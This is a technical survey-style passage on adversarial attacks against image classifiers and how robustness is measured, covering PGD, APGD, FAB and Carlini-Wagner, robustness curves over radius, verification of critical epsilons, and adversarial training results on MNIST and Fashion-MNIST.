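A sign step moves a pixel by α however small the gradient is. This makes the step size easier to choose but prevents the attack from settling. If the loss is highest when a pixel has risen by 0.105, an attack that starts from the original image with steps of 0.01 will keep alternating between 0.10 and 0.11. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) notes that such steps can fail to converge even on convex problems, the easiest kind to optimise.

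Under an ℓ2 limit, the best direction for a perturbation is the gradient itself rather than its sign, so PGD divides the gradient by its ℓ2 norm and multiplies the result by α. If only two pixels have nonzero gradients, with values 3 and 4, the sign step moves both by α, while the ℓ2 step moves them by 0.6α and 0.8α. The projection also changes, scaling any perturbation longer than ε down to length ε.

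### The choice of loss

PGD usually climbs the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network gives to the correct label y. The network computes its probabilities from ten raw scores, the logits z. The gradient of the loss is

−(1 − p_y) · ∇z_y + Σ p_i · ∇z_i

where the sum runs over the wrong labels i. When the network is very confident, p_y is almost 1 and every other probability is almost 0, so all the terms nearly vanish. A computer may round them to exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, and the attack stops moving even if an adversarial example lies close by.

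A network can become this confident without becoming any more robust. Multiplying all its logits by 1,000 leaves every label unchanged but pushes p_y towards 1 on the images it gets right. An alternative loss, which Carlini and Wagner popularised, avoids the probabilities and uses the logits directly:

(highest logit of a wrong label) − z_y

This difference is positive exactly when the network misclassifies the image, but it depends on the scale of the logits. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) divides it by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. If the three highest logits are 8, 5 and 2, with the correct label first, the difference is −3 and the ratio is −3/6, or −0.5. Multiplying the logits by ten changes the difference to −30 but leaves the ratio at −0.5.

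The better loss varies from network to network. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, Mądry and colleagues found that 40 PGD steps left 93.2% of images correctly classified with cross-entropy and 94.0% with the logit difference. Croce and Hein's comparison covers 43 networks, nine for MNIST and none for Fashion-MNIST. With the fixed step size that worked best most often, the average robust accuracy was 54.84% under cross-entropy and 50.42% under the logit difference.

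### Automatic step sizes

Croce and Hein also designed Auto-PGD (APGD), which adjusts its own step size, so the user chooses only the number of steps. The first step is 2ε, the full diameter of the ball. Under ℓ∞, a step that long moves every pixel with a nonzero gradient to the edge of its permitted range, so when APGD starts from the original image, its first step gives the same result as FGSM.

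The attack then checks its progress at set points, which in a run of 100 steps come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. APGD halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. It also halves it if the step size did not change at the last checkpoint and the attack has found no higher loss since then. After each halving, it returns to the image with the highest loss so far. At ε = 0.3 the step size starts at 0.6, and seven halvings would reduce it to about 0.005. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous move, to smooth the path while the steps are large.

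This schedule lets the attack search the whole ball first and a small region later. When given more iterations, APGD spends longer on the first phase, so the loss rises more slowly but ends higher. Fixed-step PGD doesn't adapt to the number of iterations. On the robust MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein examined, its loss levelled off after a few iterations unless the step size was extremely small. A large number of iterations is therefore poor evidence that an attack was strong.

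APGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions on 32 of the 43 networks with cross-entropy and on 37 with the logit difference. It lowered average robust accuracy by only 0.8 to 1.9 points more than the strongest fixed-step version, depending on the loss, while switching from cross-entropy to the logit difference had lowered it by more than 4. Croce and Hein combined two versions of APGD with two other attacks into AutoAttack, a standard test that counts a classifier as failing on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds.

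### Attacks that take no radius

FGSM, PGD and APGD search for an adversarial example within one fixed radius. Other attacks search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, whose size is called the minimal adversarial distance. One run of such an attack is enough to estimate robust accuracy at every radius, because robust accuracy at ε is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and whose minimal distance exceeds ε.

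For a two-class linear classifier, the minimal distance under ℓ2 is exactly the margin divided by the ℓ2 norm of the weights, as the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) explains. Under ℓ∞ it is exactly the margin divided by the sum of the absolute weights, which gives 4/39.2, or about 0.102, in the earlier example.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues extended this idea to networks in *DeepFool* (2015). Their attack replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current image, computes the distance to the boundary with each wrong class, and moves to the nearest boundary. It repeats these steps until the label changes. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the attack then moves the image slightly further, for example by lengthening the perturbation by 2%, to make sure it crosses the boundary.

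DeepFool is fast, but it stops at the first misclassified image it finds, and nothing in its later steps keeps that image close to the original. Carlini and Wagner's attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), makes closeness part of the goal. It minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

where f is zero or negative exactly when the attack has succeeded. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. In their MNIST test, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always succeeded but found larger perturbations, so the program searches for a suitable c for each image. To keep pixels valid without clipping, it writes each one as ½(tanh(v) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any number v. *Unifying Bilateral Filtering and Adversarial Training for Robust Neural Networks* (2018) gives this form in full.

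The ℓ∞ version also needs a threshold τ and penalises only pixel changes larger than τ. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) tried eight values of c and thirty of τ on MNIST, with up to 2,000 steps for each pair, or up to 480,000 steps per image. The experiment covered only 100 images.

Croce and Hein built the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB) to find short perturbations at a lower cost. Each round has four parts:

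1. Approximate the network linearly at the current image and find the nearest boundary, as DeepFool does.
2. Find the closest valid point on that boundary to the current image, and the closest one to the original image.
3. Move to a weighted average of these two points, with at most a tenth of the weight on the second, and overshoot by 5%.
4. If the label has changed, record the image if it is the closest so far, then go a tenth of the way back towards the original and continue from there.

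After 100 rounds, FAB searches the line between the original and the best image found for a point nearer the boundary. Both the pull towards the original and the backward step shorten the perturbation. FAB also handles MNIST's black pixels better than DeepFool does. DeepFool ignores the pixel limits when it moves to the boundary and clips afterwards, which can leave the image short of the boundary. FAB accounts for the limits from the start and makes up for blocked pixels by changing others more.

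Croce and Hein compared the average size of the perturbations that the attacks found on two of Mądry and colleagues' public MNIST networks:

| Network and norm | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner | FAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, ℓ∞ | 0.078 | not tested | 0.066 |
| Adversarial training, ℓ∞ | 0.508 | not tested | 0.326 |
| Ordinary training, ℓ2 | 1.13 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| Adversarial training, ℓ2 | 4.95 | 1.76 | 1.12 |

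The attacks give nearly the same estimates of the minimal distance on the ordinary network, but very different ones on the adversarially trained network, where DeepFool's average is 0.508. A perturbation of 0.5 is enough to turn any image uniform grey, so DeepFool badly overstates the minimal distance for many images.

FAB's distances are also upper bounds. At ε = 0.35 on the adversarially trained network, FAB with 100 restarts left 23.8% of images correctly classified, while PGD with 100 restarts left only 13.8%. So for at least a tenth of the images, a shorter perturbation existed than the one FAB found. FAB was faster, taking 1,613 seconds to measure robust accuracy at five radii on 1,000 MNIST images, while PGD took 3,825. Croce and Hein concede that PGD could save time by skipping images for which it had already found an adversarial example at a smaller radius.

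### Does PGD find the worst images?

A network's loss can have many peaks within the ball, so PGD could easily climb a low one and miss a much higher one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points in the ball around each of five MNIST images and five CIFAR-10 images. They continued each run until the loss levelled off, using both an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one.

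For each image and network, the final losses of the PGD runs fell in a narrow range with no extreme outliers, but the runs had reached different peaks. These peaks were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. The loss dipped along the line between two peaks but stayed well above its value at a random point. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher peaks than PGD, and called PGD a "universal" attack of this kind.

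The experiment supports a weaker claim than the conjecture. All 100,000 runs used the same method, so they could have missed the same maxima, and Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that isolated higher maxima may exist. Croce and Hein later reached higher losses with APGD than with fixed-step PGD on the same adversarially trained MNIST network. Small differences in loss can also affect whether the predicted label changes, since twenty restarts had lowered that network's accuracy by almost three points. PGD fails much more seriously on some networks because the gradients give it no useful search direction.

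Durgule followed PGD step by step on Fashion-MNIST to test whether an attack's path reveals how robust a network is. The study used three versions of a small convolutional network, one trained normally and two trained adversarially at radii of 0.1 and 0.2. For each version, Durgule attacked 3,000 correctly classified images with 20 steps from one random start, recording at every step the loss, the angle between successive gradients, and whether the label had changed. The main comparison used a test radius of 0.1.

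The ordinary network typically failed after the first step, and its loss rose quickly. The two adversarially trained networks had similar loss curves, with final averages of 0.388 and 0.440. But at ε = 0.2, the network trained at 0.1 had a robust accuracy of 8.35%, while the one trained at 0.2 had 68.24%. Durgule concludes that loss curves do not reliably indicate robustness.

That comparison mixes two radii. The loss curves come from attacks at 0.1, where the two networks had robust accuracies of 72.98% and 75.26%. Networks that are about equally robust at 0.1 may well have similar loss curves there, but that is no reason to expect the same at 0.2. Durgule also reports that the step at which images are first misclassified differs more clearly between the networks. But about 85% and 89% of their originally correct images were still classified correctly after a stronger attack with three restarts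 at 0.1, so most images on both networks were probably never misclassified during the recorded runs.

Durgule compared gradients by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. At the first step it averaged 0.758 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. The gradient PGD follows therefore turned much more on the second network, although the two had nearly the same robust accuracy at that radius. A gradient that turns this sharply within one step of 0.025 is a poor guide for a single long step like FGSM's, and it could also mislead a 20-step attack. Durgule did not run AutoAttack, so the robust accuracy of 68.24% at ε = 0.2 may be too high.

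## How accuracy falls as the radius grows

Durgule's two adversarially trained networks had almost the same robust accuracy at ε = 0.1 but differed by 60 percentage points at ε = 0.2. A test at 0.1 alone would have missed this difference, but a plot of robust accuracy against ε shows it. In *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019) proposed replacing single-radius results with such plots, which they called robustness curves. They plotted error, which rises with ε. Plotting accuracy instead gives a curve that starts at the clean accuracy and falls as ε grows.

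### From distances to a curve

Let dᵢ be the minimal adversarial distance of test image i, with dᵢ = 0 if the classifier gets the unmodified image wrong. Robust accuracy is then the share of images whose distance exceeds the radius:

RA(ε) = (1/N) · #{ i : dᵢ > ε }

The curve of robust accuracy against epsilon shows how the images' minimal adversarial distances are distributed. If robust accuracy drops by 20 points between two radii, 20% of the images have a minimal distance between those radii.

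The area under the curve also has a simple meaning. A single image contributes 1 to the count at every radius below dᵢ and 0 from there on. On the plot, this is a rectangle of height 1 and width dᵢ, with area dᵢ. Averaging over all N images gives

∫₀¹ RA(ε) dε = (1/N) · (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N)

so the area is the mean minimal distance. A misclassified image adds nothing to the sum but still counts in N. Under ℓ∞ the integral can stop at 1, because no pixel can change by more than that. An image with no adversarial example at all counts as 1, which can happen with a program that always gives the same answer.

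Suppose a test set has four images with distances 0, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.25. Robust accuracy is 75% up to a radius of 0.05, then 50% up to 0.10, then 25% up to 0.25, and zero beyond that. The area under the accuracy curve is 0.05 × 0.75 + 0.05 × 0.50 + 0.15 × 0.25 = 0.10, which is also the mean of the four distances.

Some researchers leave out the misclassified images. Göpfert and her co-authors define a second curve, the margin curve, which counts an image once the radius is large enough for a perturbation to change the classifier's prediction, whether or not that prediction was correct. The curve starts at zero for every classifier, so a network with 76% clean accuracy can have the same margin curve as one with 99%.

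An attack can only overestimate the minimal distance, so a curve measured with attacks lies on or above the true one.

### Digit classifiers without a defence

Hummel and colleagues measured accuracy as a function of radius for their undefended digit classifier. They ran FGSM and PGD at the same seven radii. PGD took 20 steps of 0.01 from one random start.

| ε | Accuracy under FGSM (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Gap (points) |
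|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 98.63 | 98.63 | 0.00 |
| 0.02 | 97.67 | 97.58 | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 95.03 | 93.90 | 1.13 |
| 0.10 | 84.62 | 75.14 | 9.48 |
| 0.15 | 60.20 | 32.47 | 27.73 |
| 0.20 | 27.89 | 6.02 | 21.87 |
| 0.30 | 1.72 | 0.41 | 1.31 |

The network loses less than five percentage points of accuracy up to a radius of 0.05, and then accuracy falls steeply. Under PGD it drops by almost 43 points between 0.10 and 0.15. If the points on the curve are joined by straight lines, accuracy falls below 50% at a radius of about 0.13, and the area under the curve, which estimates the mean minimal distance, is also about 0.13.

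Other undefended networks fail at much smaller radii. In 2020 Croce and Hein attacked the ordinarily trained MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had published, using PGD with 100 restarts on the first 1,000 test images. Accuracy was 91.9% at ε = 0.03, 74.6% at 0.05, 40.4% at 0.07, 12.8% at 0.09 and 2.4% at 0.11. It fell below 50% at about 0.064, half the radius at which Hummel and colleagues' network did.

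Both networks have two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones, and their clean accuracies are 98.63% and 98.7%, so neither property suggests this difference. The attacks were not equally strong, but that probably explains little of it. Even with a single start instead of 100, Croce and Hein's PGD reduced accuracy to 16.5% at 0.09 and 4.0% at 0.11. Hummel and colleagues' attack used 20 steps, enough to cross the whole ball at 0.10, and when they repeated it at 0.15 from five random starts, accuracy varied by less than 0.2 points. They trained their network for only two passes through the data, which may have affected its curve, but neither experiment isolates the cause.

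Croce and Hein's results also allow a check of the link between area and distance. Under their FAB attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification, accuracy was 92.0%, 76.1%, 42.6%, 14.4% and 2.4% at the same five radii. The area under that curve is about 0.065. The average perturbation was 0.066, excluding the 1.3% of images that the network misclassified from the start. Counting those as zero lowers the average to 0.065, which matches the area.

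### What the gap between FGSM and PGD shows

At ε = 0.15, Hummel and colleagues' network classified 60.20% of the images correctly under FGSM and 32.47% under PGD. Both attacks searched the same ball around each image, so for at least 27.73% of the test images, the ball contained an adversarial example that FGSM's single step missed. The higher accuracy under FGSM is therefore not evidence that the network is robust.

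The gap between FGSM and PGD is clear only where accuracy falls steeply, and it is tiny at both ends of the table. At 0.02, few images have an adversarial example within the radius, and the loss is close enough to linear that one step finds most of those that exist. At 0.30, nearly every image has adversarial examples within the radius, and even a crude search usually finds one. A comparison made only at 0.30, the customary MNIST radius, would show a gap of 1.3 points and make FGSM look almost as good as PGD.

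(PGD's 20 steps of 0.01 were also too short to cross the whole ball at 0.30, but with an accuracy of 0.41% there was little left to gain.)

Accuracy under FGSM can rise with ε because a longer step can overshoot a nearby adversarial example. An FGSM curve therefore cannot be read as the distribution of distances from images to their nearest adversarial examples.

### Far beyond the collapse

Under attack, the accuracy of Hummel and colleagues' network falls to 50% at less than half the usual MNIST radius of 0.3. The network Croce and Hein tested falls to 50% at between a fifth and a quarter of the usual radius. Its accuracy is only 2.4% at 0.11, so it can be no higher at 0.3.

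The two networks' accuracies differ by more than 60 percentage points at a radius of 0.10, but both are close to zero at 0.3, so a test at 0.3 can't distinguish one undefended digit classifier from another. That customary radius is useful only for networks trained to withstand it, whose accuracy stays high almost up to 0.3. To find out whether an ordinary change, such as a different architecture or longer training, makes a digit classifier more robust, researchers need to test at radii of about 0.05 to 0.15.

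### Digits and clothes at 0.1

Wong and Kolter's 2018 paper reports errors for undefended networks on both datasets at ε = 0.1. FGSM produced an error of 50.0% on MNIST and 78.0% on Fashion-MNIST, and PGD produced 81.7% and 81.9%, respectively.

Fashion-MNIST classifiers appear far more fragile than MNIST classifiers under FGSM, but equally fragile under PGD. FGSM's error was about three fifths of PGD's on MNIST and 95% of PGD's on Fashion-MNIST. Most of the difference between the datasets under FGSM arose because its single step missed adversarial examples that PGD found, so the FGSM results alone would overstate the natural robustness of MNIST classifiers at this radius.

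The equal PGD errors don't show that the datasets are equally easy to attack. They include images misclassified without any attack, which are rare on MNIST but made up 8 to 9% of Mandal's Fashion-MNIST results, so the attack itself probably caused fewer errors on Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST. Accuracy at this radius also varies widely among MNIST networks. An error of 81.7% means an accuracy of 18.3%, while Hummel and colleagues' network kept 75.14% and Croce and Hein's results put theirs between 2.4% and 12.8%. Comparing one network per dataset therefore isn't enough to tell which dataset is harder to defend.

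### Kernel machines fall more slowly

Yadav and colleagues measured how the accuracy of thirteen classifiers on Fashion-MNIST falls as the radius grows. Ten of the classifiers had no adversarial training. The researchers repeated the comparison on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, and QMNIST, a reconstruction of MNIST with more test digits. At each radius they ran both PGD and APGD and recorded the lower of the two accuracies.

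Kernel machines lost accuracy more slowly than ordinarily trained neural networks on all three datasets. Their advantage reached 40 percentage points in some ten-class tests and was larger still with only two classes. For T-shirts against bags at ε = 20/255 (about 0.078), a kernel machine trained with the logistic loss was 70.3 points more accurate than a fully connected network, whose accuracy was therefore at most 29.7%. Random guessing would score about 50%, but an attacker who sees the network's gradients can push its accuracy well below that.

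In their results, clean accuracy was also a poor predictor of accuracy at larger radii. The logistic kernel machines were among the least accurate models on unmodified Fashion-MNIST images but the most accurate at large radii. WideResNet-28-10, a large modern convolutional network, had higher clean accuracy than the much smaller LeNet but lost accuracy faster as the radius grew. On KMNIST at 40/255 (about 0.157), a logistic machine with a Gaussian kernel kept 73.4% accuracy, although its clean accuracy was lower than that of almost all the other models. A ridge-regression machine, also with a Gaussian kernel but trained with the squared error, kept 12.5%. Even LeNet with adversarial training kept only 28.0%, though it was trained at a much smaller radius than 40/255.

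A 61-point difference between two machines with the same type of kernel raises the suspicion that the attacks worked badly on one of them. Yadav and colleagues concede that attacks developed for neural networks may overstate the robustness of kernel machines, though they consider this unlikely. They also ran SPSA, which estimates gradients from the classifier's outputs instead of computing them. It exposed a serious overestimate of robustness for approximate kernel machines that replace a Laplacian kernel with random features, but not for exact kernel machines. This makes the slower decline credible, but the white-box attacks all used the cross-entropy loss, so a logit-based attack would be a useful further test.

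### How one radius can reverse a ranking

When two classifiers' accuracy curves cross, their ranking depends on the radius, so reporting a single radius can mislead. For example, suppose classifiers A and B both have perfect clean accuracy. Half of A's images have a minimal distance of 0.35 and the other half have 0.02, while all of B's images have 0.2.

| Test radius | Robust accuracy of A | Robust accuracy of B |
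|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 0% |

At ε = 0.1, classifier B gets every image right and A fails on half of them. At ε = 0.3, A still fails on half, but B fails on all of them. Both results are correct, and both radii are customary, so a researcher could support either classifier by choosing which radius to use.

The area under the curve does not resolve the conflict. The mean distance is slightly larger for B (0.2) than for A (0.185), but this average does not show that A still classifies half its images correctly at a radius where B classifies none correctly. It also gives equal weight to equal ranges of radii, which is a choice just as picking a single radius is.

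Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, proved that testing at a few more radii does not, in general, prevent misleading comparisons between classifiers. For any two finite sets of radii with no radius in common, there is a dataset with two classifiers such that the first is more robust at every radius in one set and the second is more robust at every radius in the other.

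Their proof uses points on a line and two classifiers, each a single threshold, with the thresholds far apart. All points of one class lie to the left of both thresholds and all points of the other class lie to the right, so both classifiers are perfect on unmodified data. At the radii considered, an attacker can push left-hand points across only the left threshold and right-hand points across only the right one. Each classifier's accuracy under attack therefore depends on the distances of only one class, and the two sets of distances can be chosen independently. The points can be placed in staggered clusters so that, as the radius grows, first one classifier and then the other has lost more points, which makes the accuracy curves cross any chosen number of times.

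The theorem concerns specially constructed data, so Risse and colleagues also looked for crossings among published networks and found them on CIFAR-10. At ε = 1/255, an adversarially trained network had 62% robust accuracy and one trained by Wong and Kolter's method had 57%. At 4/255, the adversarially trained network had the lower accuracy, 32% compared with 43%, and at 8/255 it had 8% compared with 27%. Among the four defended networks in the comparison, it ranked first at 1/255 and last at 8/255, though only one point below the third. Papers on CIFAR-10 routinely use radii in this range.

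Such reversals were easy to miss because few papers reported results over a wide range of radii. Risse and colleagues counted 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve gave results for only one radius, five for a handful, and five for a wide range. Three of those last five studied randomised smoothing, which produces a radius for each image anyway.

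They recommend whole curves of accuracy against radius as the standard way to compare classifiers. A curve can also show that a defence was fitted too closely to the radius used in training. Two of the networks they examined, one for MNIST and one for Fashion-MNIST, had been trained to resist perturbations of 0.1, and both curves change slope at about that radius.

### Proven distances for twelve digit networks

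All of these curves rely on attacks, so better attacks could lower them. Bosman, Berger and colleagues avoided this in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification* by using a verifier, a program that either proves that no adversarial example exists within a given radius or finds one. They call the largest radius with such a proof the critical ε of an image. In theory, it equals the minimal adversarial distance, approached from below.

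There are three objections to measuring robustness at a single radius. Someone has to choose an acceptable perturbation in advance, often without knowing enough to do so. The result doesn't show how large a perturbation any particular image tolerates. Two networks with the same robust accuracy can also differ greatly in how far beyond the chosen radius their surviving images remain correctly classified.

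Their main experiment covered twelve fully connected MNIST networks, all trained without a defence and common in verification research. For each network, they took the first 100 training images and the first 100 test images and kept those it classified correctly. They then searched a grid of 200 radii from 0.001 to 0.399, testing two radii at once. Because the balls are nested, if the verifier proves the larger radius safe, the smaller one is safe too, and if it finds an adversarial example at the smaller radius, the larger one needs no test. When a network passes at 0.003 and fails at 0.005, its critical ε for that image is recorded as 0.003. In 61 of 2,301 cases, time limits or other computing errors left a wider interval.

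The curves crossed here as well. On the training images, a network labelled "net" was correct throughout the ball for 100% of the images at ε = 0.012, compared with 93% for a larger network, "relu_4_1024". At ε = 0.04, the larger network led by 66% to 49%. A weak attack can't explain this reversal, as it could in Risse and colleagues' CIFAR-10 example. However, each network was tested on about 100 images, so the seven-point lead at ε = 0.012 represents only about seven images.

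For eleven of the twelve networks, the critical values were compatible with a log-normal distribution, meaning their logarithms follow a bell curve. In such a distribution, most images have fairly small critical values and a few have much larger ones. If this held generally, a modest sample of images would be enough to estimate the whole accuracy curve. The evidence is limited, because a statistical test on about 100 images can miss moderate departures from the log-normal shape. Bosman and colleagues also found that the critical values of most of the adversarially trained networks they examined did not follow a log-normal distribution.

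The distributions for training and test images did not differ significantly, so these networks were about as robust on new digits as on the ones they were trained on. But the digits that were easy to attack often differed from one network to another. The rank correlation between two networks' critical values, which is 1 when the images fall in the same order for both and 0 when the orders are unrelated, averaged 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images. For one pair it was only 0.13 on test images. An image's critical value therefore depends partly on the image and partly on the network.

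These distributions leave out misclassified images, so multiplying each curve by the network's clean accuracy gives its robust accuracy. Clean accuracies on the test set ranged from 75.7% to 99.6%.

### The case for a single radius

Computing a full curve takes more computation than testing a single radius. Bosman and colleagues' search averaged almost twelve verifier runs and about three and a half hours of processor time per training image, or roughly 350 hours for 100 images on one network. A fixed radius needs one run per image. Risse and colleagues used attacks instead of proofs and still describe approximate curves for large modern classifiers as very computationally demanding.

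For small undefended networks, computing time is a weak objection to measuring the complete curve. Croce and Hein's FAB with ten restarts took 161 seconds to produce the complete curve for 1,000 MNIST images, while PGD with 100 restarts took about 765 seconds per radius. On the undefended network, the FAB curve was at most 2.7 percentage points above the PGD results. But on the adversarially trained network at ε = 0.35, FAB with ten restarts left 32.0% of the images correctly classified, while PGD left only 13.8%. A quickly computed curve can therefore greatly overstate the accuracy of the defended networks that researchers most want to compare, and a fixed radius lets them use all their computing time on a stronger attack.

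A shared radius also lets researchers compare a new method with published results without rerunning the older methods, as Zhang and colleagues did. Reporting accuracy at a few radii, as Hummel and colleagues did, keeps this advantage and would reveal the reversal between A and B. By the theorem, however, this is not guaranteed to reveal every reversal.

If the largest perturbation an attacker can make is known, robust accuracy at that limit is the right measure, and the rest of the curve is irrelevant. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST don't specify such a limit. Risse and colleagues accept that a curve doesn't determine that limit either, and that when two curves cross, someone still has to judge which perturbations are small enough to matter.

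## Training a classifier against a chosen radius

A researcher can test a finished network at many radii, but most methods for making a network robust require choosing a radius before training starts. The standard method is adversarial training, which generates adversarial images throughout training and teaches the network to classify them correctly. The ε used to generate these images is the training radius, which can differ from the test radius, the ε used in evaluation.

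### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss anywhere in its ball:

min over θ of (1/N) · Σ [ max over δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, xᵢ + δ, yᵢ) ]

The attacker looks for the perturbation that gives the inner maximum, and the trainer looks for the weights that give the outer minimum. A very low value of the objective would guarantee that the training images have no adversarial examples within the chosen radius. When a classifier mislabels an image, it gives the correct label a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy loss is at least log 2, or about 0.69. If the highest loss in the ball around a training image is below that, the ball contains no adversarial example.

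For a two-class linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact solution. The worst perturbation lowers the margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights (ignoring clipping), so adversarial training of a logistic regression model minimises

log( 1 + exp( −[ m(x) − ε · (|w₁| + … + |w₇₈₄|) ] ) )

The image in the earlier example has a margin of 4, and the absolute values of the weights sum to 39.2. The image's ordinary loss is 0.018, so ordinary training would hardly adjust the weights for it. At ε = 0.1, the margin in the formula drops to 0.08 and the loss rises to 0.654, close to the 0.693 of a 50/50 prediction. Adversarial training would therefore adjust the weights much more. Each weight lowers the margin by ε times its absolute value, regardless of the pixel's value, so training shrinks the weights of pixels that contribute little to the margin.

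Neural networks have no such formula, so an attack has to estimate the inner maximum. With the settings that Mądry and colleagues used on MNIST, one training step works as follows:

1. Take a small batch of training images with their labels.
2. Attack each image with PGD against the network's current weights, using a random start, 40 steps of 0.01 and a radius of 0.3.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, keeping the original labels.
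4. Adjust the weights slightly to lower that loss, and discard the attacked images.

The attack must be rerun for each batch because the weights have changed since the last one. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting it several times per batch, since an image gets a new random start each time it reappears in training.

Step 4 needs a justification because new weights can make a different perturbation the worst one. Mądry and colleagues use Danskin's theorem, a result about functions defined by a maximum. If the loss is smooth and the attack has found the worst perturbation, a small weight change that lowers the loss at that perturbation also lowers the maximum loss. Neither condition holds exactly, because many networks contain units whose slope changes abruptly and PGD finds only local peaks. They argue that the abrupt points are too rare to matter, and that a local peak is still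 the worst point of some smaller region, so the step lowers the maximum loss over that region. Their experiments partly support this, since the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

The main drawback is the cost. Forty attack steps and one weight update take 41 gradient computations per batch, where ordinary training takes one.

### Results on MNIST at 0.3

Mądry and colleagues trained a network with two convolutional layers of 32 and 64 filters and a fully connected layer of 1,024 units. The table compares three ways of training this architecture, all tested at ε = 0.3.

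| Training | Unmodified images | FGSM | PGD, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.2% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| On FGSM images | 92.9% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| On PGD images | 98.8% | 95.6% | 93.2% |

(The 0.0% for ordinary training comes from a separate run, in which FGSM left 3.9% instead of 6.4%.)

PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 0.4 points and raised accuracy under a 40-step attack from 0% to 93.2%. The strongest attack tested, with 100 steps and 20 restarts, reduced accuracy to 89.3%. An attacker without access to the weights might instead use perturbations computed on other networks. The most successful of those tested reduced accuracy to 95.4%, so using the network's own gradients gave the attacker an advantage.

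### Larger networks resist better, up to a point

The same training fails on a network that is too small. Mądry and colleagues started with a network of 2 and 4 filters and 64 fully connected units, and doubled these numbers until they reached 16 times the original size, which is the network in the table. Small networks learned to classify unmodified digits accurately, but when trained against PGD they gave every image the same label, which an attacker cannot change.

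Mądry and colleagues attribute this to the shape of the boundary between classes. A simple boundary may separate the training images themselves but still cut through the balls around them. A boundary that goes around every ball has to bend more, which takes a larger network. The loss on PGD images fell as the networks grew.

Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019), in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, adversarially trained a similar network at widths from an eighth to four times its normal width. Robust accuracy on the MNIST test images, under a 40-step PGD attack with an epsilon of 0.3, rose from 87.1% at an eighth of the width to 89.9% at a quarter and 95.2% at half, then levelled off at about 95%. With ordinary training, even the narrowest network reached 98.8% clean accuracy.

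Robust accuracy on the training images kept rising with width, reaching 99.8% for the widest networks, but this robustness didn't carry over to new digits. The gains from adding training data levelled off at 27,000 of the 60,000 images.

### Why training on FGSM failed

FGSM training needs only two gradient computations per batch instead of 41, and the earliest adversarial training used it. The middle row of the table above shows the results of FGSM training at ε = 0.3. The network correctly classified 99.9% of FGSM images, but only 92.9% of unmodified images and none of the PGD images.

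Researchers call the first part of this result label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute a single perturbation per image, always of the same kind, so the network can learn to recognise the perturbations instead of the digits. Mądry and colleagues saw this failure at large radii. At smaller radii, FGSM and PGD often produce similar adversarial images, and when they do, FGSM is a reasonable attack to train on.

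Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, gave a more general explanation. Training on FGSM images rewards a low loss at the one point that FGSM finds. A network can achieve this as intended, by keeping its loss low throughout the ball. It can do equally well on the training objective if its loss bends sharply near each image, so that the gradient there points in a useless direction and FGSM finds only harmless images.

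They tested this on MNIST at ε = 0.3, giving FGSM the network's predicted label during training to prevent label leaking. For each network, they measured the loss FGSM reached as a percentage of the loss a strong iterative attack reached. On one convolutional architecture, this figure was 17% after ordinary training and 0% after FGSM training. On another, it fell from 25% to 0%, but on a fully connected network it fell from 49% to 16%. This fits the explanation, because the fully connected network's loss stayed closer to linear.

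Adversarial examples remained after FGSM training. One trained network misclassified only 3.7% of the images when FGSM used that network's gradient, but 29.3% when the perturbations came from a different, undefended network. It misclassified 17.1% when the attack took a small random step before computing the gradient.

### One-step training with a random start

A random step also helps the defender. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained on FGSM images, starting each attack from a random point in the ball. Each pixel first moves by a random amount between −ε and ε, then by α in the direction of the gradient's sign. The program then clips the total change to ±ε.

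The step size α was 1.25ε, or 0.375 for ε = 0.3. If the gradient is positive, a pixel whose random initial perturbation is above −0.075 ends at the limit of +0.3. This happens 62.5% of the time, and the other pixels end between 0.075 and 0.3. The network therefore trains on many intermediate perturbations, whereas plain FGSM changes every pixel by the full 0.3 except where the gradient is zero or clipping prevents it.

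On MNIST at ε = 0.3, this one-step method gave 88.77% accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts. PGD training of the same small network gave 89.90%, and both networks had 99.20% clean accuracy. Because FGSM training had produced false robustness before, Wong and colleagues also ran an exact verifier at ε = 0.1. It proved 96.8% of the test images safe for the one-step network and 96.7% for the PGD-trained one. Verification at ε = 0.3 was too large a calculation to finish.

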